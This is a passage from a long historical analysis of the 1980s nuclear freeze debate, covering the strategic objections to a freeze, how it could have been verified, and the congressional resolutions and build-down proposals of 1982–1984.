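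The critics' stronger reply was that a freeze would leave existing Soviet missiles in place. The Defense Department credited, or would soon credit, the Soviet Union with roughly 4,000 warheads capable of destroying silos, about four for every American silo. Supporters answered that a ban on missile tests would gradually reduce both sides' confidence in a first strike. Such an attack needs thousands of warheads to arrive accurately and on time, while retaliation can succeed with much less. This effect is plausible over a long freeze, but it would have made little difference in the first year or two.

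Building the MX would not have removed the Soviet warheads either. Ronald Zwart, writing as the missile was about to enter service, says it was originally meant to destroy hardened targets quickly from "a survivable system". The government never found a survivable way to base it and settled on existing Minuteman silos. Soviet planners could have destroyed the ten warheads on an MX in one of those silos by using two of their own.

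Lewis rejected the premise that stopping weapons prevents war. In his view, wars come from conflicts over national interests, and the size of the arsenals was a symptom. He thought nuclear weapons had probably helped keep the peace between the great powers for 35 years, and that a tenth of the existing number would be enough to end Western civilisation. He worried more about nuclear weapons spreading to other countries.

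That is a good argument against anyone who expected a freeze to settle the quarrel between Washington and Moscow. It is weaker against Forsberg's case about crises, because she took the quarrel as given. Lewis considered a secure deterrent essential and agreed that a ban on nuclear tests would probably be stabilising, because neither country would rely on an untested weapon.

### Old weapons and safer new ones

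Many critics who accepted that the two sides were at parity were more worried about the weapons a freeze would leave in place. Both countries had missiles in fixed silos that the other could target. One proposed remedy was the Midgetman, a small, single-warhead missile that the Air Force could move around. An attacker would not know where to aim and would gain little from destroying one. A comprehensive freeze would have banned the Midgetman along with the MX.

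Supporters replied that spare parts could keep existing weapons working for a long time. The National Academies survey gives their best example, the last B-52 bombers, which the Air Force had received in the early 1960s and expected to fly through the 1990s and perhaps beyond. Supporters thought a freeze of five to ten years would cause no real problem and one of 20 to 30 years would be manageable. Feiveson and von Hippel added that the Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles had entered service only since 1970, and that the submarines, which were older, could be replaced one for one under Forsberg's rules.

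These points rebut the claim that American forces would wear out, but not the argument for the Midgetman, because maintaining a Minuteman missile does not make its silo less vulnerable to attack. Freeze supporters had two better replies to the critics who wanted the Midgetman.

Most of the American programme was not designed to make American weapons safer from attack. Feiveson and von Hippel pointed out that the MX and Trident II were mainly meant to threaten Soviet missiles. Someone could oppose a comprehensive freeze because it would stop the Midgetman, which was designed to survive an attack, but that was not a reason to build the MX or Trident II.

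The Federation of American Scientists also proposed a way to reduce vulnerability without new weapons. After the freeze, each side would cut its forces by an agreed percentage every year and choose which weapons to give up. A government worried about its silos could scrap the missiles in them and keep its submarines. The plan was sensible, but if reductions did not follow the freeze, both countries would still have their most vulnerable missiles.

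A short freeze would only have delayed the Midgetman. Mobile missiles like the Midgetman also complicated arms control, since satellites could not count them as easily as silos. But the critics were right that a ban on all new weapons would block those that make a first strike pointless along with those that make it easier. A partial freeze on missiles with several warheads would have separated the two.

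The Heritage Foundation argued that modernisation had generally made nuclear weapons less dangerous. Newer American warheads were smaller than the multi-megaton ones they replaced, and newer systems had better locks against unauthorised or accidental launch. The point about locks is fair, and a treaty could have allowed for them. But American designers could use smaller warheads because their missiles had become more accurate, and that accuracy put silos at risk.

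### Air defences and submarines

Critics thought Forsberg's exemption for non-nuclear air defence and anti-submarine work was dangerous. American silos were already vulnerable, and under a freeze American bombers would face improving Soviet air defences without the B-1, the Stealth bomber or more cruise missiles. If the Soviets also learned to find American submarines, all three parts of the American nuclear force would be vulnerable at once.

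The argument is strongest for bombers. Feiveson and von Hippel conceded that bombers would become less able to reach their targets if air defences kept improving while the bombers did not. They doubted that this would matter much, since even a few bombers getting through would be a catastrophe for the country they reached.

The columnist George Will and the defence analyst James Woolsey pressed the objection in 1982. The Federation of American Scientists answered that the bombers would arrive after several salvoes of missiles, some of which American planners meant to use to clear a path through the air defences. That answer is reassuring only if the missiles survive to be fired. But if the freeze had been set to last five years, the governments could have dealt with air defences when they renewed it.

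The critics had a much weaker case on American submarines. According to Feiveson and von Hippel, the American defence establishment agreed that no foreseeable Soviet technology would threaten them. Critics said the longer range of the Trident II would give submarines more ocean to hide in. But the admiral in charge of the Navy's nuclear warfare division said the Navy was not asking for the missile because of its longer range, since the Trident I already had "a very comfortable range". A freeze would also have let both navies build quieter replacement submarines.

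Forsberg's proposal did not cover anti-submarine warfare, and Soviet planners had more cause to object to this gap than American ones. The United States had spent enormous sums on underwater listening systems, attack submarines and aircraft for hunting Soviet submarines. A freeze would have let that work continue, which would probably have favoured the United States for some years.

The 1983 House version tried to close both gaps by extending the freeze to air defences and systems that threatened missile submarines. Critics then objected, again correctly, that this made the agreement harder to negotiate and verify, but those who had demanded that a freeze cover defences could not fairly reject it for covering them.

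### Europe

In Europe, the missile counts clearly supported the critics. The National Academies survey gives about 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles that could strike American allies, and no comparable American ones. NATO had agreed in 1979 to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles from the end of 1983. A freeze agreed before then would have stopped all of these deployments and left the Soviet missiles in place, including the SS-20, which carried three warheads and was far more accurate than the missiles it replaced.

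Supporters answered that Europe's security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers, which a freeze would preserve. An American submarine can destroy a target in Russia as thoroughly as a missile in Germany can. Dean was concerned that Soviet leaders might not believe an American president would fire the submarine's missiles to save Germany. He argued in his statement that missiles on European soil would make it clear that an attack on the allies would bring American weapons down on Soviet territory.

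A count of Soviet missiles does not settle this argument, which was about commitment, or answer the objection that the Pershing II, with its very short flight time, was among the weapons most likely to push Moscow towards launch on warning. In March 1982 Brezhnev warned that if NATO deployed the new missiles, he would put the United States "in an analogous position", as Time reported. He also announced a halt to deploying medium-range missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union, which would have kept his lead there.

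A comprehensive freeze would have given Moscow a regional advantage that NATO governments had decided not to accept, and the overall parity that supporters cited did not remove it. This was a serious drawback for allies worried about being left to face the Soviet Union alone. Whether it would have made war more likely depends on how much Soviet leaders doubted the American commitment to defend those allies, which neither supporters nor opponents of the freeze could demonstrate.

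### Whether either side would still have wanted reductions

Edward Rowny, Reagan's chief negotiator in the strategic talks, agreed with the president that a freeze would leave Moscow no incentive to come down to equal levels. The Heritage Foundation gave two examples of what had moved Soviet negotiators. It said the Soviets accepted the ABM Treaty in 1972 to stop a more advanced American system, and agreed to talk about missiles in Europe only after NATO had decided to deploy its own.

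The Federation of American Scientists replied that Rowny wanted the Soviet Union to make the larger cuts, and that one-sided pressure was necessary only for one-sided reductions. Each side would freeze in return for the other's freeze, and later reduce in return for the other's reductions. This approach works if both governments want smaller arsenals, but Moscow might not have been interested in equal cuts if it was content with the arsenal it had.

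Both examples fit Warnke's view that a negotiator gains more from being able to build a weapon than from having built it. In 1972 the United States gave up most of its missile defence programme to get the ABM Treaty.

Feiveson and von Hippel questioned whether Reagan's proposed reductions would have made anyone safer. START would have limited each side to 850 ballistic missiles with 5,000 warheads, no more than 2,500 of them on land-based missiles. It would not have stopped the MX, the Trident II or any other planned counterforce weapon, so the United States could have met the limits by retiring its older, less threatening missiles.

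The limits would also have put more warheads on each missile. Five thousand warheads on 850 missiles is almost six per missile, compared with a 1982 average of a little over four on American missiles and three on Soviet ones. An attacker would have had fewer targets and more warheads for each, which makes a first strike attractive. Critics of the freeze were right that freezing arsenals is different from reducing them, but reductions that ignore the number of warheads per missile can make a crisis more dangerous.

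Moscow's behaviour does not settle the matter. In October 1983 the Soviet government formally proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations and insisted that it come before any reductions. The administration considered this propaganda. The proposal is also equally consistent with two other motives. Moscow may have liked the existing balance and wanted to keep it, as Rowny feared, or, with two-thirds of its warheads in silos, it may have been afraid of the MX.

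## Whether a freeze could have been verified

When the Soviet government proposed a freeze at the United Nations in October 1983, it said the two sides could check compliance by national technical means and through the commission that already handled complaints under SALT. According to the National Academies, the Soviets also offered "cooperative measures" if necessary. Much of the American argument about verification was over what those measures would have to be, because satellites could photograph missile bases but not the work inside warhead plants.

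People also disagreed about how much certainty to require. The Carter administration had judged SALT II "adequately" verifiable, meaning that the United States would have ample warning of any violation that mattered, even if it missed some small ones. Supporters of the freeze adopted this standard.

American analysts used the term "low confidence" for anything below a 50 per cent chance of detection. But Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought somewhat less than even odds might be enough to deter cheating. The Federation of American Scientists quoted his reasoning in September 1982. He thought such odds would probably look too risky to a Soviet planner, considering how Washington would react. The planner would not know how good American monitoring was, and over several years a defector or an accident might expose the project anyway.

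### Nuclear material and warheads

Governments make plutonium in reactors, which are large and give off a lot of heat. Anthony Fainberg told the Federation of American Scientists in March 1983 that satellites could easily show whether the Soviet military reactors had shut down. He did not think Moscow could hide new ones, because changing the balance of power would require roughly as many reactors as its entire civilian power programme had.

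Existing civilian reactors were somewhat harder to monitor. To get weapons-grade plutonium from an ordinary power reactor, its operators would have to shut it down about every two weeks. Inspectors would notice the shutdowns, and satellites might too. But about half of Soviet nuclear power capacity came from reactors that operators could refuel without shutting them down. Those would need about 20 times their normal fuel supply to make weapons material, and Fainberg was confident that on-site inspectors would catch this. The International Atomic Energy Agency already ran such inspections in other countries. The difficulty was that the Soviet Union would have to accept more of them than the United States would.

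Uranium worried Fainberg more. The plants then in general use for enriching it to weapons grade were far too big to hide. Newer centrifuge plants needed only about a tenth of the space and energy, but he tended to think nobody could run one secretly for many years. He expected laser enrichment, which might mature within five to fifteen years, to be even harder to detect. The only remedy he suggested was monitoring uranium mining.

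Even a perfect cutoff would have left both sides with the material they already had. Von Hippel estimated the American stock at about 500 tons of highly enriched uranium and 80 tons of plutonium, but had no comparable total for the Soviet stock. Fainberg warned that checking 80 tons of plutonium to within even 20 or 30 per cent would take a long time and expose many people to radiation. A 20 per cent error would be 16 tons, enough for 3,200 warheads at his rough figure of 5 kilograms per weapon.

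Either side could also take old bombs apart and use the material more efficiently. Von Hippel agreed that this might yield 10 per cent more warheads, and called the cutoff a "loose" limit that would matter over a decade or so. He pointed out that the stocks had been only about a tenth as large when President Eisenhower proposed a cutoff in 1956. He thought the governments would probably have built far fewer counterforce warheads if they had agreed to it then.

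A freeze also had to stop the manufacture of warheads. In their model treaty for the Federation of American Scientists, Paine and Karas proposed closing the specialised plants, which in the United States were the component factories at Oak Ridge and Rocky Flats and the Pantex assembly plant in Texas. They assumed that American intelligence had already found the Soviet equivalents. They estimated that a government would need at least two or three years to replace such plants secretly, and negotiators could use that time to bring all nuclear facilities and stocks under IAEA safeguards.

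Experts had the least confidence that this part of the freeze could be verified. The Reagan administration said that even highly intrusive inspection would provide very little confidence. Steven Baker, an arms control specialist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Observer that a secret stockpile could be "a loophole big enough to drive a nuclear war through". Warnke, who supported the freeze, told the Federation of American Scientists that inspectors would probably have to visit each plant at least once to confirm that it had been dismantled. Satellites might then be enough to show that it stayed closed, but nobody had worked out the procedure.

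The two sides could not have dismantled all their warhead plants, since Forsberg's rules allowed them to maintain the warheads they had. In 1983 Paine proposed that each side keep a single maintenance plant. Inspectors there would have had to distinguish repair from manufacture, which is harder than checking that a plant is shut.

### Warhead and missile tests

Seismologists had the best evidence to offer. Underground explosions and earthquakes both send out seismic waves, but in different proportions of long and short ones, so a station can usually tell them apart. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University told the Federation of American Scientists that he and a colleague had taken 1,000 events and managed to identify every one. He gave these approximate limits for the smallest explosion that seismologists could reliably identify:

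| Type of test | Stations outside the Soviet Union only | With 15 more stations inside it |
|---|---|---|
| In hard rock | 1 kiloton | Well below 1 kiloton |
| In soft rock | 2 kilotons | Below 1 kiloton |
| In a large cavity, to muffle the shock | 10 kilotons | 1 kiloton |

The limit was about 20 kilotons in 1963, when the test ban talks broke down over the number of inspections. Jeremy Stone suggested that better instruments had since done more for verification than the four disputed inspections could have. Sykes largely agreed, though he thought an inspection might still help if an earthquake had masked another signal. In the test ban talks under Carter, the Soviet Union had accepted unmanned seismic stations on its territory and a procedure for requesting inspections.

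The administration nevertheless doubted that a test ban was verifiable, and was challenging the verification rules of an earlier treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Some analysts believed that Soviet tests had repeatedly exceeded that limit. Sykes argued that they had overestimated the tests by relying on figures from Nevada, where the rock absorbs one kind of seismic wave unusually well. Using a more suitable type of wave, he found no evidence of a violation, although he admitted that not all his colleagues agreed.

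Yield measurements were uncertain by about 50 kilotons either way, so scientists could not tell a 151-kiloton test from a 149-kiloton one. Under a complete ban, seismologists would only have to show that an explosion had happened, though they would still miss the smallest tests. Hansard (1983) records a British defence minister listing parts of a freeze that could be "extremely difficult to verify", including low-yield tests, weapons research, and the production and deployment of smaller nuclear weapons.

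Missile tests were easier to detect. The United States had listening posts in Turkey, Norway and western China, a giant radar in Alaska, another on a ship, and satellites that picked up the heat of a launch. Paine and Karas estimated that engineers needed 20 to 30 flights to prove a new missile or a major modification, and expected American monitors to detect forbidden changes over such a series with high confidence. Duckett, the former CIA official, was "very confident" that they would notice significant changes fairly early during a five-year freeze. He was less comfortable with a much longer freeze, because people would look for ways around the rules.

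Space launches were the obvious way to get around a freeze on missile tests, as both he and Garwin had warned. Paine wanted to ban the encryption of telemetry, the data that a missile radios back during a test, and to require advance notice of tests. These rules would have made military tests easier to monitor but would not have covered satellite launches. Miller added that laboratory tests of important components would be hard to control.

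### Factories and deployed weapons

The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1981 that it had identified 134 major Soviet plants for the final assembly of weapons, supported by more than 3,500 installations. It listed 49 plants that produced missile equipment. The Federation of American Scientists argued that satellites would soon detect any significant activity at a closed missile plant, because nothing should be going in or out. Governments could close bomber plants in the same way if they were willing to give up new conventional bombers too.

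Miller objected that shutting the known plants does not prove that there are no others. Supporters answered that a cheat would also have to hide the trained crews, guards, support equipment and chain of command that a new weapon needs, and that American intelligence could look for all of these. William Arkin of the Institute for Policy Studies thought that secret production on a militarily significant scale would be impossible within a five-year freeze.

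A production ban was also meant to prevent breakout, a sudden build-up after secret or permitted preparation. If a treaty stopped only tests and deployment, a government could legally stockpile missiles of existing types and deploy them quickly when the treaty ended. Paine and Karas's draft would not have removed this danger completely, because it let factories keep making missile components.

Governments could also build up before a freeze began. At the 1983 hearing, William Hyland asked how much material the Soviet Union could turn into weapons during a year of negotiations. Fainberg guessed enough for 400 warheads, and von Hippel raised this to 1,000. Stone thought this was a good reason to follow the Federation's plan to stop first and settle the details later. Stopping first would reduce the incentive to stockpile, but the two governments would have to rely on the weaker checks in the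 meantime.

Deployed silos and missile submarines would have been fairly easy to verify, because SALT had already limited them. Mobile missiles were harder to count, but the Reagan administration regularly published exact numbers of SS-20 launchers and trusted them enough to accuse Moscow of breaking its own promise to stop deploying the missile in Europe. The administration could hardly argue, then, that a freeze on those launchers was unverifiable.

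Cruise missiles were much harder to verify. Ground-launched ones traveled with launch and security vehicles that satellites could look for, but navies could put sea-launched ones on many kinds of ship and submarine, and some carried conventional warheads. Paine suggested inspecting vessels with portable radiation detectors. He also suggested banning long-range conventional cruise missiles, or allowing them only on ships that inspectors could confirm were non-nuclear. Either rule would have restricted conventional forces to make a nuclear limit easier to check.

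Supporters hoped to deal with dual-capable aircraft by adapting a SALT II rule that required visible differences between bombers equipped for nuclear weapons and similar planes built for other work. A retired intelligence official told the Federation that each side had a fairly good idea which of the other's forces had a nuclear mission, since such units had special training, communications and security. This knowledge would have helped count existing units, but a government could train others later. Many specialists who had supported SALT agreed with the administration that none of the methods for these aircraft was promising.

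### Why a complete ban might be easier to check

The campaign's main answer to these difficulties was Forsberg's claim that a total ban is easier to police than a partial one, because any activity is a violation. Warnke, for example, noted that designers usually test a new submarine missile from land first, so a ban on testing land-based missiles alone would leave monitors unsure whether a launch from land was a violation.

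The campaign also argued that a cheat would have to get past several checks. In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that a meaningful violation might have to go undetected in testing, production and deployment. Suppose, to take invented figures, that monitors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it at each stage. The chance that it escapes all three is

$$(1-0.5)^3 = 0.125$$

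or 12.5 per cent. A set of checks that analysts would individually rate as barely adequate would together catch seven attempts in eight. Fainberg made the same calculation with two checks that were each 95 per cent reliable, which would leave a cheat a 0.25 per cent chance of escaping both.

But this multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, and they probably would not be. A government that is good at hiding a factory is likely to be good at hiding a missile base. Suppose it hides half of its secret programmes well, so that monitors have only a 20 per cent chance of detecting them at each stage, and hides the other half badly, so that the chance is 80 per cent. The average chance at each stage is still 50 per cent, but 51 per cent of the well-hidden programmes escape all three checks, along with about 1 per cent of the others. In total, 26 per cent escape, about twice as many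 as before. In the extreme case, where every programme that escapes the first check also escapes the other two, half escape.

A country that cheated might also skip stages. It could copy an old warhead using material from its existing stock, without a nuclear test or new plutonium. If the warhead fits a missile already in service, there may be no new deployment to see either. That leaves only the check on warhead assembly, which experts trusted least. A new counterforce missile, by contrast, needs dozens of test flights, a production line and a place to put it. The campaign's claim that a freeze could be verified was therefore much stronger for the weapons Forsberg most wanted to stop than for extra copies of old ones.

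Even Warnke would not accept the claim "without reservation", citing the production ban. Another speaker at the 1982 hearing noted that a broader treaty would also reveal more signs of minor cheating, and the United States would then have to decide when to "call foul".

### How much cheating would matter

In the early 1980s each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads of all kinds. If the Soviet Union had secretly built 200 more, its arsenal would have grown by 1 per cent at most. The Defense Department estimated that about 4,000 Soviet warheads were accurate enough to destroy missile silos. Even if all 200 new warheads had been that accurate, and Moscow had found missiles to carry them, they would have increased that number by only 5 per cent. American submarines at sea would have been as safe as before.

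Fainberg thought it would be hard to argue that an increase of less than 50 per cent would affect the strategic balance. Stone accepted the strategic argument but said it would fail politically, because senators would never tolerate thousands of extra Soviet warheads, whatever the scientists told them about the balance. *Freeze verification*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, likewise treats the risks of cheating as largely political and as smaller than those of a continued build-up.

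The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* takes the danger more seriously, warning that Moscow might suddenly reveal a new capability during a crisis, or improve its arsenal through secret tests while the United States kept to a test ban. The concern makes more sense for a new kind of weapon than for a few extra weapons of an existing kind, but a new kind would also be harder to develop in secret.

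Hidden warheads would have mattered more once reductions began. Two hundred of them equal 1 per cent of an arsenal of 20,000 but 20 per cent of an arsenal of 1,000. Forsberg wanted the freeze to lead to deep cuts, so checks that were good enough for its first five years might not have been adequate for the cuts that followed.

### The stricter standard and the old one

Critics meant different things when they called the freeze unverifiable. The administration wanted a stricter standard than earlier administrations had applied to SALT. It argued that the United States, as an open society, would comply with a freeze, while Moscow might ignore any provisions that nobody could check. As evidence, it cited alleged Soviet violations of existing agreements. *Politics of verification*, in *World Policy Journal*, distinguishes compliance from verification. If American intelligence detects a violation,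 the monitoring has worked, but the government still has to decide how to respond.

Other critics had defended SALT II as verifiable and judged the freeze by the same standard. They thought that limits on warhead manufacture, small weapons and dual-capable systems could not be verified well enough to meet it. Inspections thorough enough to do so might be too intrusive for either government to accept, and would take a long time to negotiate. According to the National Academies survey, these critics also noted that the Reagan administration had not yet agreed internally on how to verify its own START proposal, which would have needed less inspection than a freeze. Their objections were harder to answer because they did not ask for certainty and did not oppose agreements with Moscow in general.

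### Inspections from 1986

In 1983 it was still unclear whether Moscow would let inspectors in. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and American seismologists set up stations in Kazakhstan near the main Soviet test site. The project was unofficial and did not enforce a treaty, but it showed that the Soviet authorities would accept foreign scientists and instruments near a highly secret site.

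The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the two governments signed in December 1987, went much further. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XI let inspectors check the declared sites, return at short notice a fixed number of times a year, and watch the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk continuously for up to 13 years. Anyone who had said in 1982 that Moscow would never allow such inspections was wrong, but a different Soviet leader signed the treaty, so it does not show that Brezhnev would have done so.

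The treaty also gives some support to the campaign's claim about total bans. It covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, so inspectors did not have to work out which kind of warhead a banned cruise missile carried. But it did not cover sea-launched cruise missiles or aircraft, and inspectors had no right to search the country for undeclared factories. Each side could also remove the nuclear device from a missile before destroying the missile. Inspectors could confirm that the missiles were gone, but they did not have to count warheads, measure plutonium stocks or check that a warhead plant had stopped work.

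## Congress rewrites the freeze and moderates offer alternatives, 1982–1984

Forsberg had wanted her campaign to stay out of Washington until it had strong support in congressional districts. But on 10 March 1982, Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution in the Senate. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Silvio Conte, a Republican, introduced the same text in the House. Congress cannot negotiate with a foreign government, so its members could either ask the president to seek a freeze or refuse to fund the weapons a freeze would stop. They began with the request and argued over its wording for most of two years.

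### Four versions of the freeze

| Text | Order | What would stop | What the governments should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsberg's Call, April 1980 | Freeze, then cuts | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to deliver them | "Adopt" a freeze |
| Kennedy-Hatfield, March 1982 | Freeze, then cuts by annual percentages or similar means | Testing, production and further deployment of warheads, missiles and other delivery systems | "Decide when and how" to achieve a freeze |
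| Jackson-Warner, March 1982 | Cuts, then freeze | Not specified | Agree a "long-term" freeze at equal and much lower levels |
| House resolution, May 1983 | Freeze, then cuts within a time limit | As in Kennedy-Hatfield, plus air defences against nuclear bombers and systems that threaten missile submarines | Pursue "the objective of negotiating" a freeze |

Kennedy and Hatfield called the freeze an "immediate" objective but did not ask for it to begin at once. The Congressional Research Service still summarised their resolution as a call for an immediate freeze, and many voters probably understood it that way. The senators dropped Forsberg's demand that both sides simply stop and left the timing and method open. This meant they could win over members who expected the negotiations to take years. By April, 19 senators and 122 representatives had signed on, according to the Federation of American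 Scientists.

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, proposed a resolution that kept the word "freeze" but called for one only after the two sides had reduced their forces to equal levels. Its preamble stated that "the current nuclear force imbalance is destabilizing", so anyone who signed accepted that the Soviet Union was ahead. The Federation called the resolution an effort to "co-opt the word 'freeze'". Reagan endorsed it on 31 March.

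Once he had done so, the Congressional Research Service observed, members were arguing less about whether to freeze than about when. But Forsberg cared mostly about the order. If the freeze came last, the United States could build the MX and the Trident II while the two sides negotiated cuts, and the Soviet Union could keep building too.

### The two-vote defeat of August 1982

The Republican Senate acted first, when its Foreign Relations Committee voted 12 to 5 on 9 June for a resolution that praised Reagan's START proposal and did not mention a freeze. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected even to this resolution, reporting in September that Congress had no constitutional power to pass it.

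In the Democratic House, the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 28 to 8 on 23 June for a freeze followed by reductions. It also called for prompt U.S. approval of SALT II, the step many of the specialists wanted most, if the United States could adequately verify compliance.

The full House debated this resolution on 5 August. Opponents offered a substitute along Jackson-Warner lines, with reductions first and a freeze afterwards, and the White House lobbied hard for it. Members adopted the substitute by 204 votes to 202, and it would have failed if one supporter had switched sides. The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125, so most members could tell their constituents they had voted for a freeze of some kind.

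The campaign had lost by much less than political analysts had predicted. After the November elections, its supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats, according to the National Academies survey, and they tried again in the new Congress.

### The resolution of May 1983

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new freeze resolution in March 1983 by 27 votes to 9. All but one of the Democrats supported it, as did four Republicans. Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended* warned that a victory in the full House would be "somewhat deceptive", because the text differed from the one that had lost in August.

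Opponents no longer had the votes to defeat the resolution, so they tried to delay it and load it with amendments. In *The nuclear freeze resolution*, written for an Illinois magazine, Robert Mackay counts 42 hours of debate on six different days, much of it about whether the resolution would bind the president. The resolution's sponsors gave conflicting answers. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, pictured the committee's chairman, Clement Zablocki, standing on two stools labelled "binding" and "not binding" as they slid apart.

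On 21 April the Democratic leaders won a 214 to 194 vote to shorten the debate, which disposed of about 40 pending amendments, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983). The House passed the resolution on 4 May. The congressional roll-call database Voteview lists the result as 278 to 149 (*98th Congress > House > Vote 83*), seven votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

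By then members had added a long list of qualifications:

- Until the two countries ratified an agreement, the United States could go on modernising and deploying nuclear weapons.
- It could also deploy the new NATO missiles in Europe if there was no agreement with Moscow.
- A freeze would have to allow either side to replace nuclear weapons and delivery vehicles one for one with others of the same type.
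- A freeze should not prevent the United States from taking measures with its strategic systems to protect American lives.

The first two conceded less than they seemed to. Forsberg's freeze was mutual, so it also would not have restrained the United States until the Soviet Union agreed to it. But members who had voted for the first clause could hardly cite the resolution as a reason to oppose the MX before then.

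The House's replacement clause would have weakened the freeze's ban on production. Forsberg had allowed one-for-one replacement of submarines, but otherwise mainly maintenance. If both sides could replace every kind of missile, they could keep their missile factories open, and monitors could no longer treat an operating plant as a violation. The clause therefore also weakened one of the campaign's best arguments about verification.

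Just before the final vote, the House voted 221 to 203 for another amendment backed by Reagan's supporters, this one from Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat. It called for reductions "to be achieved within a reasonable, specified period of time", which the negotiators would set. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that both sides in the House took this to mean that the freeze would end if the reductions did not come in time. On that reading, a government that wanted to start building again would only have to refuse to agree on cuts. But freeze supporters had always said that a freeze should lead to reductions, and the amendment answered critics who feared that Moscow would accept the freeze and stop there.

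Both sides claimed victory. Supporters said the freeze still came first, while Robert Michel, the Republican leader, declared that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". Michel had the better case on the wording. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment and considered the text much improved, but said he still could not responsibly support the resolution. He complained that the House wanted both a freeze and a stable balance of forces, which he considered incompatible, though someone who believed the forces were already equal would have seen no contradiction.

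Sources differ on the aim of one of the amendments. According to Voteview's summary, it provided for research and safety improvements to assure American nuclear "superiority". The National Academies survey describes its aim as keeping American forces from being inferior to Soviet ones. The survey's version fits better with the resolution's opening, which refers to "essential equivalence".

### The Senate says no

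The Senate's 1983 text still had the phrase "when and how", according to the Unitarian Universalist Association's *Nuclear Freeze 1983 General Resolution* (1983), which endorsed the text. In March, Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* counted 34 of the 100 senators in favour. The Foreign Relations Committee had no majority for either the freeze or a rival plan called the build-down, and in September it sent both to the full Senate without recommending either.

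Kennedy forced a vote on 31 October by offering the freeze as an amendment to a bill raising the federal debt limit. The existing limit was due to expire at midnight, according to the Congressional Record (1983), and the majority leader was urging senators to finish quickly. The Senate voted 58 to 40 (Voteview, *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*) to table the amendment, which killed it without a direct vote on its merits. Kennedy's side had not expected to win but wanted every senator on record before the election year began.

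### The MX as a test

The freeze vote carried little political risk for members of Congress because it did not stop any weapon, while a vote on the MX could. Markey linked the two during the House debate, telling Reagan's supporters that they could want the MX and Trident, but "We don't want to build them."

Congress had already held up the MX missile in December 1982, when it withheld the money to manufacture the first five until the administration produced an adequate plan for basing them. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze movement with stimulating it.

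The freeze movement probably contributed to congressional resistance to the MX missile, but it was not the only cause. On 23 March 1982, less than two weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee voted 9 to 0 to withhold money for building the missile and putting it in silos until the administration chose a suitable basing plan. The full committee agreed six days later. These senators objected to buying an expensive missile without a safe place to put it, and were not seeking a freeze.

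Cockburn and Ridgeway also thought it highly unlikely that Congress would accept any new basing plan as invulnerable. Reagan got around this difficulty by appointing a commission under Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's former national security adviser. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, which were vulnerable to attack, and developing the mobile Midgetman missile for later. The House endorsed the recommendations on 24 May, and Reagan thanked members of both parties in a statement (Reagan Library, 1983).

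The House approved the commission's plan for the missile twenty days after it passed the freeze on 4 May. The National Academies survey confirms that some members supported both, but does not give the number. The freeze vote, which 149 members opposed and about eight missed, provides a rough minimum. If as many members voted on the plan as on the freeze, the plan needed at least 214 votes to pass. Even if everyone who had opposed the freeze or missed that vote backed the plan, more than 50 supporters of the freeze must have joined them.

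Those members could argue that they had voted for a mutual freeze and that Moscow had not agreed to one. Some may have accepted the administration's argument that the MX would help in the negotiations. But Forsberg had proposed the freeze above all to stop weapons like the MX, so it was a serious failure for the campaign that its supporters in Congress felt free to vote for the missile.

### The build-down

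Several moderate senators disliked both the freeze and START. They thought START required too much of the Soviet Union, which would have had to rebuild its forces around fewer land-based missiles, and they wanted to reduce the arsenals without giving up modernisation. They proposed a build-down, in which a country would have to retire two old warheads for each new one it deployed.

Suppose a country has 10,000 warheads and deploys *n* new ones. It ends up with

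$$10{,}000 + n - 2n = 10{,}000 - n$$

Under the two-for-one build-down proposal, a country with 10,000 warheads that deployed 1,000 new ones would have to retire 2,000 old ones, leaving it with 9,000. If it deployed no new warheads, it would not have to retire any.

The build-down idea had been circulating for some months. The Federation of American Scientists had included a "guaranteed build-down" in its hearing of March 1983, and an amendment to the House resolution proposed that committees study it. Harvard specialist Steven Miller wrote in *Politics Over Promise* (1984) that disappointment with negotiated arms control was as common among its supporters as among its critics, and that analysts were struggling to find new formulas.

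The build-down answered two of the specialists' objections to a freeze. Reductions would begin at once rather than after a second agreement, and both sides could replace vulnerable missiles with safer ones such as the Midgetman. The build-down was also almost as easy to explain as the freeze, and it appealed to senators because they could support new weapons and arms reductions with the same vote.

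The build-down offered the campaign much less, because it set terms for doing what Forsberg feared, replacing old warheads with more dangerous ones. The planned MX force would account for all 1,000 new warheads in the example. The United States could have met the requirement by retiring 2,000 warheads from old submarines. Its arsenal would have been a tenth smaller, but it would have threatened more Soviet silos and had fewer weapons safe at sea. Negotiators could have discouraged this by requiring more retirements for each new warhead on a large land-based missile, but they would then have been bargaining weapon by weapon again.

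The rule also reduces arsenals only as fast as countries deploy new weapons. To go from 10,000 warheads to 5,000 at two for one, a country would have to deploy 5,000 new warheads and retire all 10,000 old ones.

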